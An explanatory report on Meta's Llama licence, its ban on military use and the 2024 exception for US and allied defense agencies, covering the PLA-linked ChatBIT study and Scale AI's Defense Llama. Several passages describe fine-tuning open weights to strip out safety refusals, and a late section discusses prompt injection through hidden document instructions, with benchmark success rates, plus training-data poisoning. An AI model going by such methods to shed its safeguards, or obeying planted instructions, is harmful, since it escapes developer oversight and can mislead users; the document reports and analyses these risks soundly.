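# Meta's 2024 decision to allow US defense and national security use of Llama

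## What did Llama's rules say about military use, and could Meta enforce them?

On 4 November 2024, Meta announced that US defense and national security agencies and their suppliers could use its Llama language models. Meta's published rules for Llama forbade military use, as Gizmodo pointed out the same day. Meta kept those rules but made an exception, which reportedly also covered similar agencies in the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to Startup Daily.

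Llama is a family of large language models that Meta has released since 2023. A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word and adding it to the sequence, as Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* for Llama explains. Training sets the model's parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that store what it has learned. Anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model without further help from its maker. They can also fine-tune it by training it further on selected examples to change how it answers.

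Llama is an open-weight model, because Meta lets people download the weights. OpenAI's GPT-4 is a hosted model: users send their questions to servers that OpenAI or a cloud company runs, and they never hold the weights themselves. This matters a great deal for rules about use. The developer of a hosted model can limit a user's queries or ban the account, as Klyman, in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, describes. Meta has no such hold over a downloaded copy of Llama, and Meta states that it cannot see what users put into such a copy or what comes out. (Some customers reach Llama through cloud companies such as Amazon or Microsoft, which may add terms of their own.)

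Meta calls Llama "open source". GZERO Media noted that some advocates of open-source software dispute the label because Meta attaches usage rules. In its FAQ entry on whether Llama is open source, Meta describes a "bespoke commercial license".

That licence gives the rules legal force. Meta lists the forbidden uses in a separate document, the acceptable use policy, which would have little legal force by itself. Under Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), a person accepts the terms by clicking a button or by using or distributing any part of the model. The agreement incorporates the policy "by reference", so a breach of the policy is a breach of contract. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* has the same provision. Anyone who passes Llama 3.2 on to others must include a copy of the agreement, so that the next user is under the same terms.

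### The military clause

Meta barred military use from the beginning. The *LLaMA License Agreement*, which covered the first models, released in February 2023, allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited use for "military purposes", nuclear technology, surveillance and biometric processing. When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, it moved the military ban into an acceptable use policy and reworded it.

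Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits using the model for activities that present a risk of death or bodily harm. The first item on its list of such activities is "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", along with anything subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US export rules for weapons and related technical data. The list also includes weapons development, illegal drugs, the operation of critical infrastructure and self-harm.

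A careful company lawyer would probably have assumed that the clause covered even a contractor's use of Llama to sort an army's payroll queries. The heading leaves some doubt, since this use would put nobody at risk of bodily harm. But the wording favours the broader reading, because Meta lists use "related to" the military as an instance of dangerous activity and sets no further test of danger. Meta also reads the neighbouring item on critical infrastructure strictly. An electric company may not use Llama to manage a city's grid, whatever government certification it holds, but it may use Llama for work unrelated to operating the grid. Meta's FAQ defines "critical infrastructure" and "disinformation" but not "military".

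Meta repeated the clause word for word in the *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* and the *Llama 3.1 Acceptable Use Policy*. It made the first additions in the *Llama 3.2 Acceptable Use Policy* on 25 September 2024, less than six weeks before it announced the exception. Meta extended the clause to activities subject to two US statutes, the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 and the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1997. It also added an item elsewhere in the policy that forbids users to circumvent or remove usage restrictions and safety measures, a rule that the 2023 research licence had contained in similar words. Both additions remain in the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*.

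In August 2026, Meta was still publishing the Llama 3 policy on its developer site with the military clause intact. Acen (2025), in *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI*, writes that Meta "adjusted its policy" in November 2024, but Meta changed only its practice and left the text as it was. Meta's FAQ describes a procedure for exceptions. Government agencies, their partners and researchers whose intended use the policy prohibits can send a detailed request, which Meta promises to consider case by case.

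Meta released Muse Glimmer, a newer open-weight model small enough for a personal computer, under a less restrictive licence than Llama's on 10 August 2026 (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). The model uses Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that Klyman counts among those without use restrictions. Meta's documentation for the model, *Muse-Glimmer-30B-GGUF*, lists uses that break the law or the Apache terms as out of scope, but does not list military use. The documentation also links to a usage policy, but the Apache licence does not incorporate one. Meta also plans to release the weights of the more capable Muse Spark 1.2, according to Fortune (2026).

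### What Meta can do about a breach

If Meta learns that someone is using Llama for weapons research, it may terminate the agreement under the Llama 3.2 licence, and the user must then delete the model and stop using it. The 2023 research licence had stricter terms, since any breach ended it automatically. Under both licences, termination changes only the user's legal position. The model file still works, and Meta cannot switch it off or check whether the user deleted it or made a copy first.

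To enforce its rules, Meta would first have to find out about a breach, which is difficult. The Llama 3 policy gives an email address for reporting violations and unlicensed use, but this helps only if someone who has seen a violation reports it. Meta would not see work done on a closed military network.

Meta could also sue. The licence places disputes under California law and gives the California courts exclusive jurisdiction. That is a serious threat to an American company, but a judgment against a Chinese military institute would have little effect unless a Chinese court agreed to enforce it. Even between Western parties, the law is unsettled. Klyman notes that the use restrictions in Responsible AI Licenses, a comparable family of licences, had not been tested in court, and that few people are paid to enforce such terms. A 2023 survey that Klyman draws on found that only three of ten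 leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies at all.

A developer can also try to enforce its rules by training the model to refuse certain requests. Klyman observes that the risks Meta targeted in Llama 2's safety training closely match its acceptable use policy. But the results of this training are stored in the weights, so anyone who has them can fine-tune the model to answer requests it used to refuse.

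### ChatBIT

The best-known breach became public on 1 November 2024, three days before Meta's announcement. Pomfret and Pang reported for Reuters, in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, that researchers linked to China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), had used Llama to build a tool called ChatBIT. The researchers had described the tool in a Chinese defense journal some months earlier.

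*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) has six authors. Three are at the Beijing Institute of Technology, one is at Minzu University, and two, Geng Guotong and Li Weiwei, are at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. The paper is about open-source intelligence, which is intelligence from publicly available material and is unrelated to open-source software. Language models often invent facts, which makes them unreliable for this work. To reduce the problem, the team collected about 100,000 dialogue records on military subjects from the internet and used them to fine-tune a Llama model with 13 billion parameters.

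Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot that other researchers had made from Llama, on questions of military knowledge. ChatBIT scored 2.39 points higher on BLEU and between 1.59 and 3.21 points higher on three versions of ROUGE. Both measures count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer, usually on a scale of 0 to 100. An answer can share most of its words with the reference and still get the important fact wrong. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ChatBIT is more accurate and reliable, but a lead of two or three points on these measures is weak evidence for that.

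The news report made the result sound stronger. Pomfret and Pang wrote that ChatBIT outperformed some models "roughly 90% as capable" as OpenAI's ChatGPT-4, and added that the researchers had not explained how they defined performance. The figure probably originated in a claim reported by Cheung (2024) in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute. Cheung writes that Vicuna-13B, the chatbot that ChatBIT beat, had allegedly achieved 90 percent relative to GPT-4 on a different test. Cheung also relays two examples from the ChatBIT paper. Asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT gave a full and correct answer where Vicuna gave a wrong one, and it gave a more detailed explanation of a Chinese metric for evaluating weapons. These examples add little because the researchers chose which ones to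 print.

Accounts also differ on which Llama the team used, but it was very probably the first. Pomfret and Pang name "Llama 2 13B" and date its release to February 2023, and The Japan Times (2024) printed the same model name. However, Meta released the first Llama in February 2023, and its *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) gives 18 July 2023 as the release date of Llama 2. The abstract of the Chinese paper names "LLaMA-13B", and The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* has "Llama-13B". Cheung calls the model a version of Llama 2 but cites Meta's paper of February 2023 for it.

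Military researchers in China obtained the first Llama even though Meta had tried to restrict it to vetted applicants. Meta gave the weights only to approved researchers and government organisations, but within weeks a user of the message board 4chan posted a link to the entire package, including the 13-billion-parameter model, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Anybody could then download and alter it, as Fortune (2023) reported. The ChatBIT team may have used the leaked copy or obtained one in some other way. In either case, the 2023 research licence's flat ban on "military purposes" applied to them.

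Meta cited the later policy in its reply to Reuters. Molly Montgomery, its director of public policy, called any use by the PLA "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy", and the company said it took measures to prevent misuse. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that the project had achieved much. She told Pomfret and Pang that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) that developers use to train such models.

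Pineau's comparison is a little unfair, since fine-tuning always uses far less data than the original training and relies on the base model's existing ability. She also had an interest in playing the matter down. But the small margins over Vicuna support her point, and by November 2024 the underlying model was 21 months old. Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities, and the researchers did not say whether anyone had put it into service. They wrote that they would explore its use in strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

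Other Chinese papers from the same year are in some ways clearer breaches. Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state company that the US has designated as having ties to the PLA, used Llama 2 for electronic warfare in simulated air combat. The Llama 2 policy plainly applied to this model. According to Cheung, Llama chose the settings for jamming enemy radar while separate learning agents adjusted the tactics from moment to moment, and reward scores for jamming strategies improved by about 25 to 31 percent. Researchers at an institute of the arms manufacturer NORINCO explored using Llama 2 to control simulated forces in military exercises.

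A June 2024 paper describes using Llama for "intelligence policing", which Pomfret and Pang summarise as processing large amounts of data to improve police decisions. Cheung mentions that such methods are being studied in Yueqing, Zhejiang Province, for tasks such as summarising incidents and classifying events. It is less clear that this broke Meta's rules. Policing is not military use, and the Llama 2 policy has no equivalent of the 2023 licence's ban on surveillance, restricting only the handling of sensitive personal information.

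All of this is research, and a published paper is weak evidence of what an army uses. The security company Recorded Future (2025) later judged it likely that the PLA and China's defense industry had procured generative AI for intelligence work and that parts of the military were beginning to use it.

Cheung calls Meta's restrictions "paper tigers". That seems right for the PLA but too strong for the ban in general because, as Klyman argues, most companies are not bad actors and may follow a clear policy even where nobody enforces it. A US defense contractor has lawyers who read licences, assets within reach of a California court, and a government customer that would not want to depend on software whose licence Meta could terminate. ChatBIT is direct evidence only about foreign users. The restraint of American firms is an inference from their incentives, but a fairly safe one, and it implies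 that the ban constrained US military contractors more than a rival military's researchers.

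## What did Meta permit in November 2024, and why?

On 4 November 2024, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in a blog post, *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, that Meta was making Llama available to US government agencies, "including those that are working on defense and national security applications", and to private companies supporting their work. Anyone could already download the model, but Meta had banned its military use, so the announcement gave these users permission to use it for defense work. The post also disclosed that some US contractors were already doing so, even though they had good reason to obey the ban.

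Clegg named fourteen partners. Six are cloud and data companies: Amazon Web Services, Databricks, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle and Snowflake. Five are contractors and consultancies: Accenture Federal Services, Booz Allen, Deloitte, Leidos and Lockheed Martin. The other three, Anduril, Palantir and Scale AI, are defense technology companies. He named no military or intelligence agency.

Some uses were already under way. Oracle was building a tool to condense aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster, and Lockheed Martin was using Llama to write code and analyze data. Scale AI was fine-tuning it for a more directly military use, "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities". Clegg presented other uses only as things language models could do, such as planning logistics, tracking terrorist financing and strengthening cyber defenses.

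Clegg mentioned neither the ban nor an exception to it, but journalists reported both. Bloomberg, in a story republished by NDTV, quoted the military clause and reported that Meta was making an exception for US defense agencies and their contractors. The New York Times, in a story carried by the Deccan Herald, also called it an exception. The policy binds the people who use Llama, and Meta is free to let one user do what it forbids another to do. Zena Assaad was therefore not quite right when she wrote, in a critical commentary for AIhub (2024), that the decision appeared to contravene Meta's own policy.

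### The terms of the exception

Meta does not appear to have published any terms. Bloomberg reported that Meta would have no say in how the agencies or its partners used Llama. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that countries using AI for national security were responsible for doing so ethically and in accordance with international law. Clegg wrote the same and cited the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding statement of principles that the US launched in 2023. Neither these statements nor the declaration gives Meta a way to object to a particular use.

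It is therefore unclear whether any military use is still forbidden for users the exception covers. Meta's published policy has separate bans on weapon development, malicious code and the operation of transport technology, and Meta has not said whether the exception lifts those too. This matters for Anduril, which makes armed drones, and may matter for Scale AI if the "vulnerabilities" it was looking for included flaws in an adversary's software that someone would then write code to exploit. Meta may have set few further limits, or none it meant to enforce, but that is a guess based on Bloomberg's report.

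It is also not public whether the permission takes the form of signed agreements, whether Meta can withdraw it, or whether a subcontractor has to apply. Clegg described a whole category of users, but under the procedure in Meta's FAQ, the company decides case by case. Meta (2025) later wrote that "dozens of industry stakeholders" were using Llama for the US military and intelligence community, so the permission was not limited to the fourteen companies. A small contractor would still be wise to get written confirmation from Meta instead of relying on the blog post alone.

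### An example: aircraft repair manuals

Suppose a contractor services transport planes for the US Air Force and wants to use Llama to turn the repair manuals into short checklists. The manuals fall under ITAR because they contain technical data about military equipment.

Under the published policy, the contractor may not do this. The clause names military applications and also any use for materials subject to ITAR, so the contractor could not escape it by arguing that a checklist is mere paperwork. (The paperwork is not harmless in any case, since a wrong figure for tightening a bolt could bring down a plane.)

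The exception allows the contractor to go ahead because it is a private company supporting a defense agency, and Oracle's project is nearly the same. But Meta can waive only its own rule, and ITAR is federal law. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* lists complying with trade laws and complying with the use policy as separate duties. The contractor must still keep the manuals and checklists away from foreign nationals who lack authorisation, including any on its own staff in the US. Open weights make this easier because the contractor can do all the work on its own machines. If it fine-tunes Llama on the manuals, the new model may reproduce passages from them, so the contractor should guard the new model's weights as closely as the manuals.

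The answer can depend on the customer and the task. If the firm did the same work directly for the Israeli air force, the published policy would still forbid it, because Meta's list of partner countries did not include Israel, as Bloomberg noted. If the US Air Force asked the firm to use Llama to design a new weapon for the plane, the exception would cover the customer, but nobody outside the arrangement can tell whether it would cover the work.

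### The extension to allies

In his post, Clegg referred only to America's "closest allies". A spokesperson confirmed to Bloomberg that Meta was also making Llama available to similar agencies and contractors in the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which together with the US form the Five Eyes intelligence partnership.

Meta added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, and "NATO and European Union institutions" on 23 September 2025. Joel Kaplan, Clegg's successor, announced this in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*. He did not mention the ban either, though Galvin pointed out in *Meta to grant EU institutions access to AI model Llama* (Euronews) that it was still in Llama's terms. The wording about NATO seems to cover its own bodies and not all of its members, so a Polish officer could presumably use Llama at NATO headquarters but not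 at the defense ministry in Warsaw.

For the three EU countries, the extension conflicts with another of Meta's rules. The Llama 4 policy withholds the rights to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people and companies based in the EU. A French arms manufacturer would need Meta to waive this rule too before building on such a model, and Kaplan did not say that Meta had done so. Meta's FAQ does allow a company based outside the EU to build a product on these models and sell it to customers inside. Most of the suppliers Kaplan named for the allied countries are American, so European forces could still buy Llama-based tools.

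Kaplan wrote that Meta would consider further countries "in consultation with the US government". Meta does not appear to have added any since. It said it would consult the government even though the exception is a matter of private contract, in which the government has no formal part.

A day before Kaplan's post, the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's purchasing agency, had approved Llama for use across the government. This approval was separate from the exception, which defense agencies already had and civilian offices had never needed for tasks such as drafting letters. GSA (2025) described its task as checking that Llama met federal requirements and giving agencies consistent access to it. The approval spared each agency from doing the same checks itself. Meta explained in *Accelerating AI Adoption Across the Federal Government* (2025) that there had been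 no procurement negotiations because the models were free.

### Meta's argument

Clegg argued that a global open standard for AI models would probably emerge, as Linux and Android had in their fields, whether or not the US took part. Industry and finance around the world would then build on it, so he preferred an American standard to a Chinese one. He argued that use by the US government would help American models become that standard.

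The comparison with Linux and Android is doubtful. An app written for Android will not run on an iPhone until someone rewrites it, so every new app gives people a reason to stay with Android. Language models take instructions in ordinary language, and a developer can often swap one for another with little more than retesting. The software that runs them is not tied to one family either. Hugging Face reported that llama.cpp, a program named after Meta's Llama models, could run Meta's newer Muse Glimmer on the day of its release. Switching still takes work, since a user must repeat any fine-tuning and security review. That work is probably greatest in a military, so Meta's argument is stronger there than elsewhere.

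Llama did not become the standard. It had a "middling reaction" from users and in independent rankings, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), and in April 2026 Meta made a clean break from it with Muse Spark, a proprietary model. Engadget's *Meta is making its Llama AI models available to more governments* mentioned in September 2025 that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had suggested that safety concerns might keep the company from releasing its most advanced work openly. Meta may have believed that America needed its own open standard, but it was not willing to release its best model openly under all circumstances. It has since moved partway back toward open release with Muse Glimmer and the promised release of Muse Spark 1.2.

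The worry about Chinese competition has held up better. Fortune reported that by August 2026, when Zuckerberg again made the case for American open models in an essay, open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot were getting close to the American frontier. But Clegg never explained what would go wrong if the world built on them. He wrote only that the standard should rest on openness, transparency and accountability. One possible harm is that a Chinese developer might train a model to avoid certain political subjects, or hide a flaw in it that outsiders would struggle to find. These concerns are real, but open weights reduce them. A Brazilian bank could retrain a Chinese model and run it where its maker cannot reach it, so the bank would not depend on Beijing. The Pentagon can use Llama without depending on Meta for the same reason.

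Llama is also an imperfect example of the openness Clegg had in mind. Meyer noted in *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* (2024) that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of "open source", had just issued a definition of open-source AI that Llama did not meet, partly because Meta does not disclose the training data.

Clegg did not explain why a permission for US agencies would affect what the rest of the world adopts, and the connection is hard to see. A few dozen agencies and contractors add too few users to explain it, since the New York Times reported that people had downloaded Meta's models more than 350 million times by August 2024. Shared improvements are not a convincing explanation either. On Meta's earnings call of 30 October 2024, Zuckerberg told investors that the more widely people adopted Llama, the more improvements would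 "flow back to all of our products" (Meta, *Third Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call*, 2024). That may be true of a start-up that publishes its code, but it is much less true of a military team working with secret data on a closed network, and the Llama licence does not oblige anyone to share what they build.

Reputation is a more plausible link. A bank or a foreign ministry might reason that a model fit for American intelligence agencies is safe enough for its own files. Cloud companies that prepare Llama for secret government data can sell the same skills to other cautious customers, and allied forces may want tools that match those of the US. The 2025 extension fits this last explanation, though the governments it reached were already close to Washington. For countries choosing between American and Chinese technology, a link with the US military could equally count against Llama. Assaad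 argued in AIhub that the decision posed a moral dilemma for everyone who used the software.

### Other explanations

Most of the evidence suggests that the announcement was not a response to the Reuters report on ChatBIT three days earlier, although the timing is suggestive and many readers took it as one. Meyer thought a reaction unlikely because Meta could hardly have arranged so many partnerships in a couple of days. The products took even longer to develop. Lockheed Martin had already put Llama into its systems, and Scale AI presented Defense Llama, its version for military users, on the same day as Clegg's post.

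Zuckerberg had also hinted at the programme on Meta's earnings call two days before the Reuters report, when he said that the company was "working with the public sector to adopt Llama across the US government". A spokesperson declined to elaborate when The Verge asked, according to Tecknowloggy's *Meta is pushing for the government to use its AI* (2024), a repost of the Verge article. The remark is imperfect evidence that the programme was not a response to the report, because Zuckerberg did not mention the military and Reuters had asked Meta for comment before publishing. Still, Meta would have had to learn of the story weeks or months earlier for it to have prompted the whole programme.

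A White House memorandum is a more likely explanation for the timing. On 24 October 2024, President Biden directed national security agencies to adopt AI faster and make it easier to buy. He had ordered officials to draft the memorandum a year earlier, so companies knew it was coming and could prepare. That would explain why the products were ready by early November, though there is no direct evidence that Meta planned around the memorandum.

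ChatBIT may well have influenced how Meta presented the decision. Two people with knowledge of the company told The New York Times that executives feared harsh regulation of open-source AI, and that the Reuters report had heightened those fears. Michael McCaul, the Republican chair of the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, cited the report as proof that the US needed the ENFORCE Act, a bill to control AI exports. Such controls would threaten Meta's whole approach, because posting weights on the internet exports them to everyone. Officials who relied on Llama would have a reason to oppose a rule that stopped Meta from releasing it.

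This motive probably explains more of Clegg's post than any other. Contractors needed only a private letter to start work, and some had evidently started without a public announcement, so a public post about American values and Chinese rivals makes more sense as a message to Washington. It came the day before a presidential election, and Bloomberg noted that the move could help Zuckerberg build relationships with elected officials. Donald Trump had recently suggested that he might try to jail Zuckerberg if elected.

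Meta also answered the charge that its openness had helped China. In a statement that Meyer quoted, the company called a single, outdated Llama model irrelevant because Chinese companies were releasing their own open models at least as fast as American companies. This is a fair defense of open release, but it is hard to reconcile with Clegg's claim that such models help the US keep its technological edge. For both claims to hold, a new Llama model would have to help the American military much more than an old one helps the Chinese military, even though Chinese researchers can download the new model on the day it comes out.

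Direct income does little to explain the decision, since agencies pay Meta nothing for the model itself and advertising brought in $39.9 billion of the company's $40.6 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2024. By contrast, the GSA's other AI suppliers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, offered the government their paid products at steep discounts, according to BNN Bloomberg (2025). Meta did have some indirect interests, as it was an investor in Scale AI. It has since moved into military hardware too. In the post that extended Llama to the allies, Kaplan also promoted wearable devices for US soldiers that Meta was developing with Anduril, one of the original fourteen partners.

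## What has Llama been used for in defense work?

The most publicly documented military use of Llama is Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 that Scale AI fine-tuned for US military and intelligence staff. Scale launched it on the day of Meta's announcement. The other known uses are mostly paperwork and maintenance, and nearly all the evidence for them comes from companies with a commercial interest.

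### How Scale AI made Defense Llama

Scale AI wanted a model that would discuss warfare. Dan Tadross, Scale's head of federal delivery and a Marine Corps reservist, told DefenseScoop in *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* that commercial models refuse many questions on the subject. He thought this sensible for the general public, but the models kept refusing after Scale had set them up on secure military networks for approved officials. Tadross said an officer working through an exercise will slam the laptop closed if the model recommends a diplomatic solution.

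Scale's main remedy was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on questions paired with good answers. Scale drew on military doctrine, international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) and Pentagon policy on armed conflict and the ethics of AI. Officers would not trust a model that wrote like a social media user, so Scale also changed the model's tone using reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide further training. US intelligence agencies already had style guides, so Tadross's team wrote many examples that followed them. According to Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024), the model writes in the style of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees those agencies.

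The ChatBIT researchers had also fine-tuned a Llama model on military material, so the basic method was available to both the US and Chinese militaries. Fine-tuning usually changes how a model answers more than the information it contains, so its main effect on Defense Llama was probably to make information already in Llama 3 accessible.

Tadross demonstrated this by putting the same questions to Defense Llama and another commercial model, including one about choosing a munition and one about the tactics Iran had used against coalition forces. The other model declined both, while Defense Llama answered at length. This is decent evidence that Scale had reduced the refusals, but weak evidence of the answers' quality, since Scale picked the questions and Tadross himself vouched for the answer on Iran. The information in that answer could also have been found in a newspaper archive.

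Scale offers the model only in government-controlled environments within Donovan, its platform for government customers. Tadross said some users from combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or a field such as cyber operations, already had access on certain networks. DefenseScoop reported that officials were trying it in several classified environments, but Tadross would not name the networks or the units. Scale also described the model as "available for integration" into command and control systems, which does not mean anyone had done so. The demonstration is independent evidence that the model worked, but public information about who used it comes only from Scale.

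### When did Meta give permission?

DefenseScoop reported that Scale had fine-tuned the model "over the last year". Meta released Llama 3 only in April 2024, so either the phrase is imprecise or Scale began with something else, such as an older model or collecting training data. Neither Scale nor DefenseScoop says when Meta gave permission.

Meta almost certainly gave Scale permission to build Defense Llama before the public announcement. Scale calls the model a collaboration with Meta and defense experts, and its launch post includes an endorsement from David Wehner, Meta's chief strategy officer. Scale therefore probably worked for some months under a private arrangement, while Meta's published policy forbade everyone else to do the same. Meta also did more than give permission, although Scale does not explain what Meta contributed.

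Since Llama 3.2, Meta's policy has forbidden users to remove safety measures. Training a successor to Defense Llama to stop refusing questions about warfare could well break that rule, so a company that built one on Llama 4 would be wise to ask Meta to waive it along with the military clause.

### The advertised answer

In late 2024, The Intercept asked munitions experts to assess an answer from Defense Llama that Scale had published in an image on the chatbot's web page. In the example, an imaginary user asks which bombs of a particular guided type a fighter jet could use to destroy a concrete building while limiting damage around it, and the chatbot recommends three.

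The experts considered the answer useless. Trevor Ball, a former Army bomb disposal technician, found that it mixed up weapon designations and included one that the US does not have. N.R. Jenzen-Jones, director of the consultancy Armament Research Services, called it too generic to help almost any user. They also criticized the question because it specified a type of weapon, which ruled out those that planners generally choose to limit damage, and gave no information about the building except its material. Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, said that no American targeting team was using such a model to choose weapons, and that anyone who suggested it would be "laughed out of the room".

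A human specialist would have challenged that question. Scale had trained Defense Llama to stop refusing military questions, which may have made it more willing to go along with a bad one. A developer can train a model to answer military questions and still correct a user's mistaken assumptions, but Scale has not said whether it trained Defense Llama to do both.

Jessica Dorsey, a law scholar at Utrecht University, objected that planners who consulted such a tool would seem to be bypassing their obligations under the law of armed conflict, which requires them to take feasible precautions to spare civilians. The choice of bomb is only one of these precautions. Bryant made a similar point about American practice, in which a team of experts decides on a target together.

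Scale's spokesperson, Heather Horniak, replied that the image merely showed that a customised model could respond to military questions. She called it "ridiculous" to treat a hypothetical example on a website as the output of the deployed product. Scale then added a caption saying the image was for demonstration only. It did not answer when The Intercept asked whether military customers were using the model in this way.

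Horniak was right that the picture proves little about the product. A marketing team may have written the answer, and even a real answer from the model would not show how often it makes mistakes. The Intercept could not test Defense Llama because the public has no access to it. But Scale chose this example to advertise a model whose responses it called "accurate", and the errors suggest that nobody who knew the subject had checked the example.

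The Intercept also wrote that Scale had used the same scenario in its demonstration for DefenseScoop. The two questions were similar, but Tadross's version left the type of weapon open, and Defense Llama's answer included considerations, such as the distance to civilian buildings, that the advertised answer had left out. The live answer may therefore have been better, though no munitions expert seems to have reviewed it.

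### Other uses

Lockheed Martin (2024) added Llama to LMText Navigator, an internal tool that processes large amounts of text and other data on the company's own premises. It said that more than 40,000 of its US employees were "already using the capability". This figure is the company's own, and it may count everyone who used the tool, including people who started before Llama was added. If tens of thousands of employees were using Llama for defense work by the day of Meta's announcement, Lockheed Martin too must have had earlier permission, or must have believed that internal office work fell outside the ban.

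The most specific example from the armed forces is a pilot that Meta worked on with the Army's Combined Arms Support Command, which trains soldiers in supply and maintenance. The pilot combined AI with augmented and virtual reality to speed up routine repairs. This description comes from Meta, as reported in MediaPost's *Meta Makes Its AI Models Available To US Military, Government Allies*. The pilot shows that the Army was interested, but not that mechanics now use the system or how much of the benefit came from Llama rather than the headsets.

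The evidence for Oracle's aircraft maintenance tool also comes from Meta, and TechRadar's *Meta is letting the US military use its Llama AI model* repeats the claim without any figures. According to Army Technology, IBM was making Llama available to national security agencies through watsonx, its platform for business AI, but this doesn't show that any agency became a customer.

The official record is thinner. The GSA's approval confirms that agencies could obtain Llama, but not that any military unit had adopted it.

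Scale and Lockheed Martin published no performance measurements with their announcements. Neither reported, for example, whether staff officers produced better plans with the model than without it. A count of users cannot show whether the model helps, because people also use employer-provided tools that save them little time.

The Pentagon may know more than it has published. The Intercept noted that the Pentagon's AI office had selected Scale in early 2024 to develop a way of testing language models for military planning. Scale began selling the military its own model that same year. An evaluation by someone else would be more convincing, though Scale's dual role does not make its tests bad.

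Scale's business with the Pentagon has since grown quickly. Bloomberg Law's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) reports that Scale won contracts worth $100 million in September 2025 and $500 million in May 2026 to sort through data and help with decisions. Tadross said the Pentagon had been "pushing the limits" of the earlier deal. The contracts show strong demand for Scale's services, but they are poor evidence about the use of Llama. Donovan could already run other companies' models in 2024, so the Pentagon may be paying for work that doesn't involve Llama.

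### Reliability and security

The munitions experts' criticism is part of a broader objection that a general-purpose model trained on public text is too unreliable and too insecure for military work. Much of what a planner needs to know is secret and therefore missing from the training data, so the model may invent it. The public material on weapons also contains many errors. Jenzen-Jones warned that a user without specialist knowledge is less likely to question wrong technical details.

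Scale's work on tone could make invented facts harder to catch, because readers are less likely to doubt them in the measured prose of an intelligence report than in a chatty message. Tadross also expected the technology to reduce the number of people who pull information together at headquarters, so that fewer people could reach a decision faster. This is the main benefit he claimed, but those same people are in a position to notice a wrong figure. Whether faster decisions with fewer staff are worth that risk depends on how often the model makes errors and how many of them the remaining staff catch, and Scale has not published either number.

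Using language models in defense work raises several security concerns. Users of a hosted model send their questions, which may be secret, to someone else's servers. An adversary could plant misleading text on the web in the hope that developers will train on it. With an open-weight model, the adversary can also download the same base model and search at leisure for inputs that make it fail. An attacker can also hide instructions in a document, and a model that reads the document may follow them.

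Open weights address the worry about hosted models well because, as GSA pointed out, agencies keep full control over how they process and store their data. An agency can also test one version and keep using it without the risk that the developer will change or withdraw it. Tadross argued more generally that not adopting these tools was riskier than adopting them "in a measured and responsible way".

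Fine-tuning on an agency's own data can teach the model military vocabulary and some missing facts, but the model can still invent others, and a hidden flaw from the original training may remain. For factual questions, it is usually safer to have the model search approved documents and show the passage it relied on, so the user can check it.

Hosting a model locally does little to protect it against instructions hidden in the documents it reads. About 28 percent of such attacks succeeded against Meta's newer model, Muse Glimmer, in a benchmark test that Meta ran. The rates for two comparable models from other developers were about 26 and 40 percent. These results are not for Llama or a military system, and a careful operator would add further safeguards. But the weakness matters for intelligence work in particular, because analysts have to read documents that adversaries wrote, even on the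 most isolated network.

The objection is therefore strongest for targeting and for intelligence from hostile sources. It is much weaker for writing code or finding a page in a repair manual, where a person can check the result before anyone relies on it. Apart from Defense Llama, most of the uses of Llama that have been described in more detail are of this safer kind.

### From Llama to Muse

Meta's newer models are called Muse and have different terms. Muse Glimmer's licence has no military clause, so a US contractor needs no exception to use it for defense work. The licence doesn't require a Chinese military institute to get one either, although Meta's documentation rules out uses that violate trade laws.

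On 15 October 2026 Meta released the weights of a far more capable model, as it had promised in August. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters that can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers, so a military office could operate it in a locked room without a data centre. The model comes under a new Muse Model License, which Meta says has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use it for free. Meta does not mention military use in the announcement, so a defense contractor should read the licence closely before assuming it is as permissive as Muse Glimmer's.

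Meta's most advanced models are not available for download. Meta released Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full on 12 October (Riley, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models*) and intends to keep Muse Wonder proprietary (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Riley reports that Meta could not rule out a high risk that Muse Wonder Full would help with chemical or biological weapons if it ran without safeguards. Some of those safeguards are separate filters around the model, which anyone with the weights could leave out.

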